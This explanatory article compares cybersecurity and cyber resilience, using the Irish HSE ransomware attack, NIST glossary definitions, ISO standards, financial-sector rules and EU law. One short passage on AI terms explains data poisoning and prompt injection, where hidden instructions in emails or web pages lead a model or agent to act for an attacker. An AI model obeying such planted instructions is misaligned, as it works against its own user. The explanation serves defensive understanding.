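# Cyber Resilience and Cybersecurity: Definitions, the NIST Glossary and the Resilience of AI Systems

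## What do cybersecurity and resilience mean, and where did the idea of resilience come from?

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computers, networks and information so that they stay confidential, unaltered and available. Cyber resilience is the ability of a system, or an organization that depends on one, to keep its essential functions going through an attack or failure, then recover and adapt. The two overlap a good deal (backups serve both), but an organization can be good at one and poor at the other.

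### The attack on Ireland's health service

Early on May 14, 2021, criminals launched ransomware called Conti on the computers of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services. Ransomware encrypts files so that their owner cannot read them, and the criminals then demand money for the key. They demanded almost $20 million, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's report *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). The HSE did not pay. It shut down its whole network, which served about 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations, to stop Conti from spreading. The shutdown also cut off systems that Conti had not reached.

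Whether the HSE could have kept the criminals out is a separate question from whether doctors could still treat patients after the criminals got in, and the evidence on the two questions differs.

Better cybersecurity could probably have stopped the break-in. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, traces it to a fraudulent email with an Excel file attached. An employee opened the file on March 18, on a workstation whose antivirus software hadn't been updated for over a year. Over the next eight weeks, the attackers took over administrators' accounts, copied data and moved into seven hospitals. The HSE received several warnings in the last days, including an email from its antivirus provider on May 13, but didn't open an investigation. Beaumont Hospital in Dublin and the Department of Health, whose networks had trusted connections to the HSE's,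 detected the same attack through their own monitoring and stopped it before it could encrypt much.

Patients could still get some treatment, but not all. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked telephones all at once, and switched to paper, mobile phones and fax. Radiology departments could still take X-rays, but they could not look up earlier images or send new ones to another hospital. Radiotherapy stopped at five centers, and urgent cases went to private hospitals. The head of the HSE said at a press briefing that there was no indication that any patient had died as a result, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. That statement comes from the organization under review and covers only deaths. The HSE also cancelled many appointments, and the Comptroller and Auditor General found it difficult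 to separate the effect on waiting lists from that of Covid-19.

PwC found that the response teams could not start with the most urgent work because nobody had listed the most important clinical systems. The parts of the service that still kept paper records were arguably the best able to carry on. Recovery lasted until September 21, when the HSE had restored all its servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. Even this recovery depended heavily on the criminals, who had posted a link to a working decryption key on May 20 without being paid. The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only occasionally, and without the key it would very likely have lost data and taken considerably longer to recover.

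The Comptroller and Auditor General compared the HSE's times with averages that IBM had calculated from 550 organizations with data breaches. The HSE learned of its breach after 57 days, compared with an average of 207, but then took 130 days to contain it and restore service, compared with an average of 70. The 57-day figure makes the HSE's detection look better than it was, because the attackers revealed the breach themselves when they set off the ransomware that day.

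A more recent attack did less damage. On Monday, October 26, 2026, the University of New Mexico's health system diverted ambulances for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery for the rest of the day, according to Greig's *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (2026). Greig's *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (2026) reports that by Wednesday all its facilities were fully functional and it had paid no ransom. It is hard to say how much good preparation helped. The attackers claimed to have reached 36,000 systems, while officials said the attack had hit only end-user devices and no core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). If the officials are right, there was less to repair. The gang also claimed to be offering its keys for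 free, as in Ireland. On the same Monday the White House announced a pilot program for rural hospitals. On the assumption that some attacks will succeed, the program includes physical backup devices so that a hospital can go on giving critical care after one.

### The basic vocabulary

Security specialists usually classify the harm from an attack as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is lost when information is disclosed to people with no right to see it, integrity when information is altered or destroyed without authorization, and availability when access to it is interrupted. The Irish attackers caused all three losses. They stole patients' data and locked staff out of the rest, and some records were never recovered.

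*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) builds on those definitions. It is a handbook from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that develops security standards and guidelines for federal computer systems. Other organizations may follow these voluntarily. The handbook adds harms that don't fit well under the older headings. For example, an intruder may use a hospital's computers for their own purposes without disrupting anything, staff may stop trusting a system that still works, or a fault may spread to other organizations.

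NIST uses "adversity" to mean adverse conditions, stresses, attacks and compromises, whether deliberate or accidental, so a flood in the server room and a network break-in both count. The handbook focuses mainly on the advanced persistent threat, which is a skilled, well-resourced attacker who stays hidden in a system for a long time and adapts to its defenders. Ross and colleagues assume that such an attacker will get in and stay. They reason that modern systems are too large and complex to be free of weaknesses, and that defenders can seldom be certain they have removed a stealthy intruder. Sometimes defenders can only hope to slow the intruder down until the organization has finished its most important job.

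This is a premise for planning, not a measurement of how often it happens. Many attackers are far less capable. The HSE in Ireland took four months to recover from a fairly simple attack. PwC judged that the criminals had used relatively well-known techniques, and that an attacker who targeted medical devices or destroyed data on a large scale could have done far more damage.

An essential function is a task that the system must keep performing, even if it drops other tasks. In a hospital, emergency surgery is essential, but payroll can wait a few days. Someone has to decide beforehand which functions are essential, and the HSE had failed to do this for its clinical systems. The choice can be hard because, as Ross and colleagues accept, defenders may sacrifice less critical parts of a system to contain an attack.

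Graceful degradation means losing performance gradually and safely instead of failing all at once. The Irish radiology departments came close to this when they kept taking X-rays after they could no longer share them. The radiotherapy centers stopped because they had no such reduced mode.

### From forests to computer networks

Resilience became a technical term in ecology before it did in computer security. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, separated two properties that ecologists had both called stability. He kept that word for the first property, which Psych Safety's summary of the paper, published under the same title, describes as the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He used resilience to mean persistence, the capacity to absorb change and still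 keep the same relationships between populations. One of his examples was the spruce budworm, an insect whose periodic outbreaks kill large numbers of fir trees in Canadian forests. These forests are far from stable, but they persist, and the outbreaks help preserve their mixture of trees.

In 1996 Holling gave the contrast new names, calling the speed of return to equilibrium "engineering resilience" and the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system "ecological resilience". *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience* (Ludwig, Walker and Holling, 1997) examines systems with more than one stable state. A simple model shows why a system can have one kind of resilience without the other. Suppose that a quantity x, such as the amount of plant life in a lake, changes at a rate f(x) and rests at the value x\*. After a small push, the deviation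 from x\* shrinks roughly as e^(−λt), where λ = −f′(x\*), so the speed of return depends only on the slope of f at x\*. The largest push that the lake can absorb depends on the distance from x\* to the nearest tipping point, beyond which x moves toward another resting value. Because the slope and the distance can vary independently, a system can recover quickly from every small shock and still collapse under a slightly larger one.

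Computer services can have the same weakness. A service that restarts a failed machine within seconds has a high speed of return, but a single thorough attack can still destroy it if its only backups are on the same network as the originals.

How much computer security took from ecology is debatable. Limn's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* traces resilience, as a norm for critical systems, to Holling's 1973 paper. One of its key examples is *Brittle Power*, a book in which Amory and L. Hunter Lovins called for a "design science of resilience" and acknowledged their debt to Holling. SEBoK's *Resilience (glossary)* (2025), an entry in a systems engineering reference work, mentions the word's uses in ecology, psychology and materials science but says those definitions do not apply. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the ideal of a resilient infrastructure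 probably owes something to Holling, while the methods for building one came largely from computer engineering.

Fault-tolerant computing is the older source of those methods. A fault-tolerant computer keeps working correctly when part of its hardware or software fails. A classic design runs the same calculation on three processors and takes the majority answer, so one faulty processor doesn't change the result. This works as long as the processors fail independently. An attacker who knows a flaw in one of three identical processors can use it against all three, and the majority vote then gives no protection.

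Survivability research in the 1990s took deliberate attacks into account. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute defined survivability as a system's capability to fulfill its mission in a timely manner in the presence of attacks, failures or accidents. They emphasized essential services rather than every component. Ross and colleagues build on both fields, but they point out that survivability engineering typically assumes detectable disruptions. They adapted the older principles to account for intruders who stay hidden.

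The official wording on resilience came from US infrastructure policy. By 2010 the Department of Homeland Security defined resilience as the ability to adapt to changing conditions and to prepare for, withstand and rapidly recover from disruption. Presidential Policy Directive 21, which Barack Obama signed in 2013, used nearly the same words for critical infrastructure and specified that disruptions included deliberate attacks, accidents and natural events. Its title, *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, listed security and resilience as separate aims.

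By then MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, had developed its Cyber Resiliency Engineering Framework, published in 2011. NIST based its own framework on MITRE's, issued it in 2019 and revised it in December 2021. Three of the five people who wrote the revision worked at MITRE. The NIST framework's four goals are to anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. These include both of Holling's ideas, since recovering means returning to an earlier state and adapting is a way of persisting through change. Ross and colleagues compare a resilient system to the human body, which cannot always regain its former health after an injury but can adapt.

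The spelling "cyber resiliency" is specific to this framework. "Cyber resilience" is the general term, and many organizations use it to mean good security practice and continuity planning, with little attention to how engineers design the system.

### Terms for AI systems

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or an X-ray image, into an output, such as an answer or a suggested diagnosis. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers in the function, often billions of them. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a large body of examples.

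Data poisoning means corrupting those examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. The damage is stored in the model's weights, where it is hard to find. Prompt injection requires no access to the training. An attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them instead of its user's. An AI agent is a model that can take actions, often over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a hospital's booking system. If an injection succeeds, the agent may act on the attacker's instructions as well as produce a bad answer.

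NIST's latest documents call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because of an executive order of September 29, 2026, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains that federal agencies must now write "SI" instead of "AI". NIST has not changed its earlier publications, so both terms are in use. The new name does not indicate how capable a system is. NIST applies it even to predictive models, which are far from "superintelligence" in the usual sense of a machine that far surpasses human beings. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* already defines "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system that makes predictions,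 recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

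## How does the NIST glossary define resilience, and why does it hold so many definitions?

NIST's online glossary listed eleven items under "resilience" on May 30, 2026, which come down to seven different definitions without the copies and near-copies. There are so many because NIST fills the glossary with text from its existing publications and doesn't choose between them. A service that keeps running at reduced capacity during an attack can be resilient under one definition and not under another.

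### How NIST compiles the glossary

Kissel's *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* (2013) was selective and left out many definitions, especially those from older NIST publications. NIST's *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* (2018) announced an online database that would collect definitions rather than select them. NIST copies the definitions from its own standards, guidelines and reports, and from CNSSI 4009, the glossary of the committee that sets security policy for US national security systems. The database is meant to help readers notice when a term has several definitions and find one they can use.

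*Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* (Paulsen and Byers, 2019), also known as NIST IR 7298 Rev. 3, replaced Kissel's report and sets out the rules for the glossary. NIST copies each definition word for word, errors included, and only from final publications. When a newer publication supersedes an old one, NIST marks the old definition but keeps it. NIST lists definitions by the rank of their source, using seven ranks that run from federal law at the top to superseded documents at the bottom.

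This order doesn't reliably show which definitions have more authority. In May 2026 the first definition of "resilience" came from an engineering handbook, and the third used the wording of a presidential directive. The order seems to depend on which publication NIST copied each definition from, not on who first wrote it. The first nine definitions each come from at least one Special Publication (SP), NIST's main series of guidelines, and the last two come from an interagency report. On the front page of its *Glossary*, NIST warns against treating any of the definitions as "official" or "preferred", except that some come directly from laws, regulations or presidential directives.

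NIST sometimes removes old sources from its glossary entries. In 2025, the *cyber resiliency* entry listed as sources SP 800-172, a publication on protecting sensitive government information, and its companion SP 800-172A. By July 2026, NIST had replaced both with the new revision, SP 800-172r3, but the wording of the definitions had not changed. A related entry, *designing for cyber resiliency and survivability*, still listed the two older publications as late as March 2026.

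Collecting definitions in this way is useful because someone reading a contract from 2012 can find out what "resilience" meant in the guideline the contract cites, even if a more selective glossary might have deleted that definition. The drawback is that a supplier who has promised a "resilient" service can search the list for the most lenient meaning. NIST tells readers to interpret each definition in the context of its source, but they can use the page without doing so.

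### The eleven items under "resilience"

Three of the eleven definitions are versions of one text about information systems, from NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (SP 800-39, 2011). Under that definition, a resilient information system can operate under "adverse conditions or stress", even in a "degraded or debilitated state", as long as it maintains its essential capabilities. It can also recover "in a time frame consistent with mission needs". SP 800-137, a guide to continuous monitoring, removes the words "of an information system", so the definition could apply to anything. SP 800-53 Rev. 5, NIST's catalog of security controls, keeps those words but corrects the grammar. Read literally, the SP 800-39 sentence describes an ability to "continue to" recover, as if the system were already recovering.

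SP 800-39 also supplies a cross-reference, "See Information System Resilience", which counts as one of the eleven items. In September 2025, NIST's entry for *information system resilience* had seven items, all of which also appear under "resilience". One was the same cross-reference, so the entry referred readers to itself. Two others concerned organizations and critical infrastructure, while the SP 800-53 definition, which is about information systems, was missing.

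Two more items repeat the definition from Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), the ability to "prepare for and adapt to changing conditions" and to "withstand and recover rapidly" from disruption, whatever the cause. They differ only in that one has "disruption" and the other "disruptions". Three NIST reports on satellites and positioning services credit PPD-21 for the text. Two of them use the plural, as Ross and colleagues do when they quote the directive, but the third, IR 8441, uses the singular. The singular also appears in the version Ross and colleagues quote from Circular A-130, the White House budget office's 2016 policy on managing federal information. IR 8441 may have miscopied the directive, or copied the circular and credited the directive. Because the glossary copies definitions verbatim, the variant became a separate definition.

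Circular A-130 causes a more serious confusion, because NIST credits it for two different texts, the one about preparing and adapting and the SP 800-53 version of the one about information systems. Both credits may be correct. Ross and colleagues quote the SP 800-53 text under the heading "information system resilience", which the circular probably defines separately from "resilience". Either way, a footnote that reads only "resilience, OMB Circular A-130" doesn't show which definition is meant.

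SP 800-30 Rev. 1, NIST's guide to risk assessment, has the narrowest definition. It keeps the phrase about a degraded or debilitated state but replaces adverse conditions with attack. It requires an information system to keep operating "while under attack" and then rapidly recover the capabilities its essential functions need.

*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (SP 800-34 Rev. 1; Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) defines resilience as the ability to "quickly adapt and recover" from known or unknown changes to the environment. The definition does not require anything to keep working during a disruption, perhaps because the guide is about plans for restoring systems afterwards. It is the only definition under "resilience" that specifies the means, which are risk management, contingency planning and continuity planning.

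The shortest definition comes from the handbook of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE): "The ability to maintain required capability in the face of adversity." SEBoK gives INCOSE's wording without "required". The word lets an organization decide in advance how much capability it needs. Without it, any loss of capability might count as a failure.

The last two items come from IR 8074 Vol. 2, a report on international cybersecurity standards. One originated in a 2010 report by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advised the US government, and defines resilience as the ability to reduce the "magnitude and/or duration" of disruptive events. The other is from a 2009 standard by ASIS, an association of security professionals. NIST evidently copied only the second half of that definition, because the item starts mid-sentence with "can also be defined as the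 adaptive capability of an organization".

### Neighboring entries

The entry "cyber resiliency" has two items. Both contain the sentence listing the four goals of the NIST and MITRE framework: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. The longer item, from Ross and colleagues, adds that the purpose is to let an organization achieve its objectives in a "contested cyber environment", which they define as one where advanced attackers and others contend for control or use of computing resources. The glossary leaves out their note that cyber resiliency can be a property of anything from a single system to a whole nation.

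NIST calls a system *securely resilient* if it stays in a secure state throughout a disruption, including while it switches between normal and degraded modes. Ross and colleagues pair the term with "resilient otherwise", for a system that keeps operating but is not fully secure. For example, a hospital might switch off password checks so that doctors can open records during an emergency. The records system would then be resilient otherwise, because doctors could still use it but so could anyone else with access to a keyboard.

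The NIST glossary also has two nearly identical definitions of *operational resilience*. CNSSI 4009 defines it as the ability of systems to "resist, absorb, and recover from or adapt to" a harmful event. The version from Ross and colleagues adds a comma after "recover from" and a "the" later in the sentence. They credit this version to CNSSI 4009, yet elsewhere in the same handbook they quote the text without either change. The comma slightly affects the meaning, because a reader could take adapting as an alternative to resisting, absorbing and recovering together, instead of only to recovering.

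### The definitions compared

The table combines copies and near-copies. "Information system resilience" has no row because all its definitions already appear under "resilience".

| Definition | Whose resilience | Attacks only, or all adversity | Degraded operation | Time limit on recovery | Anticipation and adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-39 and its two variants | An information system (not specified in SP 800-137) | All | Allowed if essential capabilities continue | Whatever the mission needs | Neither required |
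| PPD-21 and Circular A-130 | Not specified | All | Not mentioned | "Rapidly" | Preparation and adaptation required |
| SP 800-30 | An information system | Attacks only | Allowed | "Rapidly" | Neither required |
| SP 800-34 | Not specified | All changes to the environment | Not mentioned | "Quickly" | Adaptation required, through planning |
| INCOSE handbook | Not specified | All | Allowed down to the required level | None; recovery not mentioned | Neither required |
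| Infrastructure council | Critical infrastructure or an enterprise | All | Implied | "Rapidly", but recovery is optional | Both optional |
| ASIS standard | An organization | Any changing environment | Not mentioned | None; recovery not mentioned | Adaptation required |
| Cyber resiliency | Anything from a system to a nation | All | Not mentioned | None | Both required |
| Operational resilience | Systems | All | Not mentioned | None | Adaptation can replace recovery |
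| Securely resilient | A system | All | Allowed if the system stays secure | None; recovery not mentioned | Neither required |

None of these definitions sets a recovery time in hours or days. SP 800-39 comes closest to a usable limit, because an organization can work out how long its mission can wait and compare that with the actual recovery time. The terms "rapidly" and "quickly" are more open to interpretation. A system that returns to exactly its former condition would meet the definitions in SP 800-39, SP 800-30 and the INCOSE handbook, whereas PPD-21, SP 800-34 and the cyber resiliency framework require some ability to adapt.

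### A worked example

Suppose attackers flood a hospital's online booking service with traffic, and for six hours it handles only 30% of its usual bookings. Staff then restore full service but change nothing afterwards.

Every definition in the table describes an ability, and one incident is only evidence of an ability. A hospital that made no changes after this attack might still be able to make them. The question is therefore which definitions the hospital could fairly claim to have met based on these six hours.

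Under SP 800-39, the answer depends on two facts missing from the story. The first is whether the essential work got done. If urgent bookings make up 20% of the usual load and the service gave them priority, 30% was enough. If it served whoever connected, about 70% of the urgent patients may not have got through, and the service did not maintain its essential capability. The second is how long the hospital could manage with reduced service, since six hours is acceptable only if it falls within that limit.

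The INCOSE definition depends only on whether 30% met the required level. If it did, the service could have stayed at 30% indefinitely and still qualified, because the definition does not mention recovery. The service probably meets the SP 800-30 definition, which allows degraded operation under attack. Readers could dispute whether six hours is rapid, but SP 800-30 applies that word only to the capabilities that essential functions need. Little of that capability had to be recovered if urgent bookings never stopped.

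PPD-21 and Circular A-130 are harder to apply, because it is unclear what counts as adapting to "changing conditions". If staff rerouted traffic and closed less important pages during the attack, they arguably adapted. If they waited until the attackers gave up, the incident shows no adaptation, and little preparation unless they were following a plan. The same question about adaptation applies to SP 800-34, which also requires the recovery to result from planning. The Irish health service's recovery would not fully qualify, since it relied heavily on the criminals' key.

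The hospital has the weakest claim to cyber resiliency. It withstood the attack and recovered, but the story doesn't show that it anticipated the attack or adapted to it. Ross and colleagues warn that skilled attackers may return after defenders have removed them. A service that still has the same weakness is open to the same attack, possibly in an improved form.

Operational resilience is easier to claim, because its definition allows a system that resists and absorbs an attack to either recover or adapt, and this one recovered. The infrastructure council's definition requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the service would have collapsed for two days without the hospital's defenses, those defenses reduced both the magnitude and the duration of the disruption. The figures don't show whether the service was securely resilient. Staff might have reached 30% by turning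 off identity checks, in which case the service would have been "resilient otherwise".

Suppose instead that the cause was a power failure. The SP 800-30 definition no longer applies, because there was no attack to withstand, so the incident doesn't show whether the service meets it. The entry on designing for cyber resiliency and survivability no longer applies either, since it covers only "compromises of cyber resources". The results under SP 800-39, PPD-21, Circular A-130, SP 800-34 and the INCOSE handbook stay the same.

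The glossary's definition of cyber resiliency also covers non-cyber threats, such as a power failure at a data center, because it concerns adversity affecting "systems that use or are enabled by cyber resources". Ross and colleagues' abstract, whose wording the glossary doesn't include, leaves out the word "systems". Read literally, it covers only adversity that itself uses or is enabled by cyber resources, which would exclude an ordinary power failure. An appendix resolves the ambiguity by including all threats to such systems, whether or not they come through a computer.

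Staff may not know the cause of an incident for some time. Ross and colleagues point out that an advanced attacker can make an intrusion look like human error, a structural failure or a natural disaster. A hospital that used the SP 800-30 definition might have to finish its investigation before it could say whether the incident counted. Failing to change anything afterwards also matters more after an attack than after a storm, because an attacker may well study the defenses before returning.

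### How to cite the glossary

NIST asks writers to cite the source publication, not the website, because the web pages change as it publishes and withdraws documents. NIST updated the definitions in September 2025 and March 2026. A good citation gives the publication's name and revision number and the reason for choosing it. The hospital might write, "We use the definition of resilience in SP 800-53 Rev. 5 because it covers a single information system and ties recovery to the needs of patients." The SP 800-30 definition would be the wrong choice for an outage report that needs to cover accidents as well as attacks.

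NIST's topic page on resilience uses only the definition about preparing and adapting, which suggests that this is its usual choice for general purposes. The page gives the source as Appendix B of SP 800-160 Vol. 2. In the 2021 revision, the definitions are in Appendix A and Appendix B is a list of acronyms, so the revision number matters even for NIST's own pages.

In May 2026, the glossary's "resilience" entry listed no AI publication. NIST directs readers who want AI terms to a separate glossary at its Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center. Several of the general definitions are broad enough to include AI systems, but the publications they come from were not written with AI systems in mind.

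## How do other standards bodies and laws define resilience?

Other standards bodies and lawmakers differ mainly on what must be resilient and what its owner must do. The European Union's financial-sector law requires firms to keep services running through a failure. Its Cyber Resilience Act, despite the name, is mostly about reducing security flaws in the products companies sell. The UK's legislation is somewhere between the two.

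### ISO's vocabulary for organizations

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes voluntary standards. The current edition of ISO 22300, its general vocabulary for this field, is *Security and resilience* (2025). It defines resilience as the "ability to absorb and adapt in a changing environment", and organizational resilience as the same ability in an organization.

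This definition is very broad and doesn't mention attacks, essential functions or recovery. A clothes shop that survived a change in fashion by changing its stock would meet it. Another ISO term, business continuity, covers most of what security specialists mean by cyber resilience. It is an organization's capability to continue delivering products and services during a disruption, within acceptable time frames and at a capacity chosen beforehand. ISO defines robustness, the ability to withstand adverse conditions, in a separate entry.

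Business continuity is easier to check because ISO ties it to quantities that each organization sets for itself. Suppose the hospital whose booking service ran at 30% for six hours had decided that it needed at least 40% of its usual capacity, which ISO calls the minimum business continuity objective. Suppose also that the harm to patients would become unacceptable after eight hours (the maximum tolerable period of disruption), and that the hospital aimed to be back at 40% within four (the recovery time objective). ISO requires the recovery time objective to be shorter than the maximum tolerable period, which leaves a margin in case recovery takes longer than planned. The hospital would have missed its target by two hours but still restored the service before the harm became unacceptable. ISO's recovery point objective limits how much recent data can be lost. A hospital that can tolerate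 losing only the last hour of bookings has to back them up at least hourly.

A separate standard, ISO 22316, gives guidance on organizational resilience. The edition in use in mid-2026, ISO's *Security and resilience* (2017), applies to organizations of any size or type and deliberately doesn't promote a uniform approach, so an organization can follow it without meeting any particular level of performance. A revision, ISO's *Security and resilience* (2026), reached the final-draft stage on July 6. Resilience First (2026), a business network, reports that the revision introduces indicators, thresholds and stress tests. The network expected ISO to publish it by November 2026.

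### A new standard for systems

In June 2026, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 9837, *Systems and software engineering*. It covers human-made systems, including products and services, but not natural ones such as Holling's forests. Its introduction describes resilience as the capabilities of systems to "avoid, withstand, and recover from adversity".

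The ISO/IEC public draft *Systems and software engineering* (2024) defines resilience as the ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity, much as the systems engineers' handbook in the NIST glossary does. A note adds that the capability required under adversity can differ from what is required in normal operation. For example, a hospital can specify one level for normal operation and another for when it is under attack. The draft also lists 14 intermediate aims, such as graceful degradation, and 44 techniques for achieving them.

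"Avoid" is the contentious word in the draft's definition. According to the draft, engineers first used resilience to mean recovering from disruption, then added withstanding it, and only recently added avoiding it. The draft includes avoidance to cover measures taken before, during and after a disruption. This makes sense for an engineer with a single budget, since moving a server out of a flood plain may be cheaper than making it waterproof. But the draft also equates resilience with achieving "one or more" of the three objectives: avoiding, withstanding and recovering. Read literally, this means a system that keeps every attacker out is resilient even if the first successful break-in would disable it. A buyer who wants continuity would have to specify withstanding and recovering explicitly.

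### Financial infrastructure and the two-hour target

Financial regulators started from a narrower problem, cyber attacks on financial market infrastructures. These are the systems through which banks and investors settle their debts to each other, such as large payment systems, securities depositories and clearing houses. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a group of securities regulators, set principles for these infrastructures. Their *Guidance on cyber resilience for financial market infrastructures* (2016) defines cyber resilience as an infrastructure's ability to "anticipate, withstand, contain and rapidly recover from a cyber attack". The definition excludes accidents, although the underlying principles cover them as operational risk.

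The guidance sets time limits for recovery, which no definition in the NIST glossary does. An infrastructure should be able to resume critical operations safely within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day, even in "extreme but plausible" scenarios. The limits exist because a firm waiting for a payment may need that money to pay someone else, so one late settlement can spread losses to firms that were not attacked.

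CPMI-IOSCO also explain why ordinary continuity plans aren't enough. Many infrastructures automatically copy data to a second site in case of a fire or flood, but during a cyberattack this can also copy malicious software and corrupted records into the backup. An attack that enters through a small customer or a supplier of a minor service can also be as dangerous as one that enters through a major bank.

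The two-hour target can conflict with restarting safely. The 2016 guidance tells infrastructures to use judgment and not to resume if that would make matters worse. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), voluntary advice published in September, warns more bluntly that an infrastructure that simply restarts within two hours may return to the same vulnerable state in which the attack occurred. If the attackers have altered data, staff may first have to compare records with those of other firms, which can take a long time. The toolkit still calls the 2016 guidance fit for purpose. It adds that AI-driven attacks can now find and exploit weaknesses in hours, so defenders have less time as well.

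CPMI and IOSCO assessed 37 financial market infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions as of February 2021. A small number had not developed response and recovery plans to meet the target, according to The Full FX's *CPMI Reports Highlights “Serious” Cyber Security Concern in FMIs*. Nearly five years earlier, regulators had asked for concrete plans within twelve months.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, adapted the CPMI-IOSCO definition for the whole financial sector. Its *Cyber Lexicon* (2023), first issued in 2018, defines cyber resilience as an organization's ability to keep carrying out its mission by anticipating and adapting to threats and other changes, and by withstanding, containing and rapidly recovering from cyber incidents. The lexicon defines cyber security separately, based on the usual properties of confidentiality,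 integrity and availability.

The change from "attack" to "incident" matters because the Financial Stability Board counts an incident whether or not anyone caused it maliciously, so a faulty software update can qualify. Commenters on the 2023 revision disagreed about this broader meaning, but the board kept it because most financial authorities already used it. The lexicon is not meant for interpreting contracts or international agreements, though the board would like legislators to adopt its terms.

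### How the requirement changes with its object

When a computer fails, an organization can have people do its work, as the Irish health service did with paper and mobile phones. That would count in the health service's favor under the Financial Stability Board's definition, which requires an organization to be able to continue its mission.

A product has no staff to keep it running during an attack, so a router or a door lock can keep working only if its manufacturer built in a reduced mode. The manufacturer may have sold the product years earlier to a customer it has never dealt with. It can still send updates, but it can't run that customer's recovery.

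When one member of a network disconnects to protect itself, other members can lose service. If every bank disconnects from a payment system under attack, each bank may be safer, but no payments get through. The 2026 CPMI-IOSCO toolkit therefore covers disconnecting and reconnecting members as well as repairing machines. The ISO/IEC draft makes the related, more general point that a system's resilience depends partly on the other systems that supply, maintain and repair it.

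A financial service has to meet the deadlines on other people's debts, and its records have to be right. If a clearing house reopened with a few trades missing, firms could be unsure what they owed each other, whereas a hospital that reopened its booking page with a few appointments missing could telephone the patients.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 on digital operational resilience for the financial sector* (2022), usually called DORA, has applied since January 17, 2025 to about 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers and investment firms. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, describes the aim as ensuring that these firms can withstand, respond to and recover from any disruption involving information and communication technology.

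In the legal definition, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, digital operational resilience is a financial entity's ability to "build, assure and review its operational integrity and reliability". The entity does this by ensuring, either itself or through suppliers, that it has the technological capabilities needed to secure its networks and information systems. Those systems must support the continued provision and quality of financial services, "including throughout disruptions". So the definition treats security as a means of keeping services running. The articles that follow use the word "recover", though the definition doesn't.

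DORA requires firms to have continuity and recovery plans and to set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function. When firms restore backups on their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the ones that failed. Small firms have lighter duties. DORA sets no general two-hour recovery limit, so a payment company and a small insurer can reasonably choose different recovery times.

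To check whether these arrangements work, all but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years, in which hired specialists imitate real attackers against live systems. The Financial Stability Board describes such a test as a controlled attempt to compromise an organization's cyber resilience, so it can cover the organization's response as well as its defenses.

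A firm must report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then submit an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first report, and a final report on the causes within a month of the latest intermediate one.

DORA's rules on suppliers are probably its most distinctive part. A firm stays fully responsible for any service it outsources. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, write certain rights of access and audit into them, and plan how to leave a supplier of a critical function without interrupting its business. EU authorities also oversee the suppliers on which the whole sector depends. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

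According to the regulation's recitals (its statement of reasons), earlier EU rules mostly made firms hold capital against operational losses. Capital can cover the losses when a payment system fails, but it can't get the system running again. Firms have complained about the cost and about having to report the same incident under several laws. In November 2025 the European Commission partly accepted the second complaint and proposed a single entry point for these reports. Concentration is a harder problem, because firms must assess the risk of depending heavily on one supplier but don't have to end that dependence. A bank can comply while using the same cloud company as most of its competitors.

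### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The full title of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) refers to "horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements", meaning requirements that apply across industries. The Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, from routers to toys, but not medical devices or cars, which have their own rules. Article 1, as given in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, defines the Act's subject as the cybersecurity of products and the handling of their vulnerabilities.

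The first part of the essential requirements in Annex I lists 13 properties that a product must have where they are relevant to its risks. Most concern prevention. For example, the product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, a secure default configuration, protection against unauthorized access, and as few openings for attackers as possible. The second part lists eight duties for manufacturers in handling vulnerabilities, including listing the software components in a product, testing it regularly, fixing flaws without delay and distributing the fixes securely, usually free of charge.

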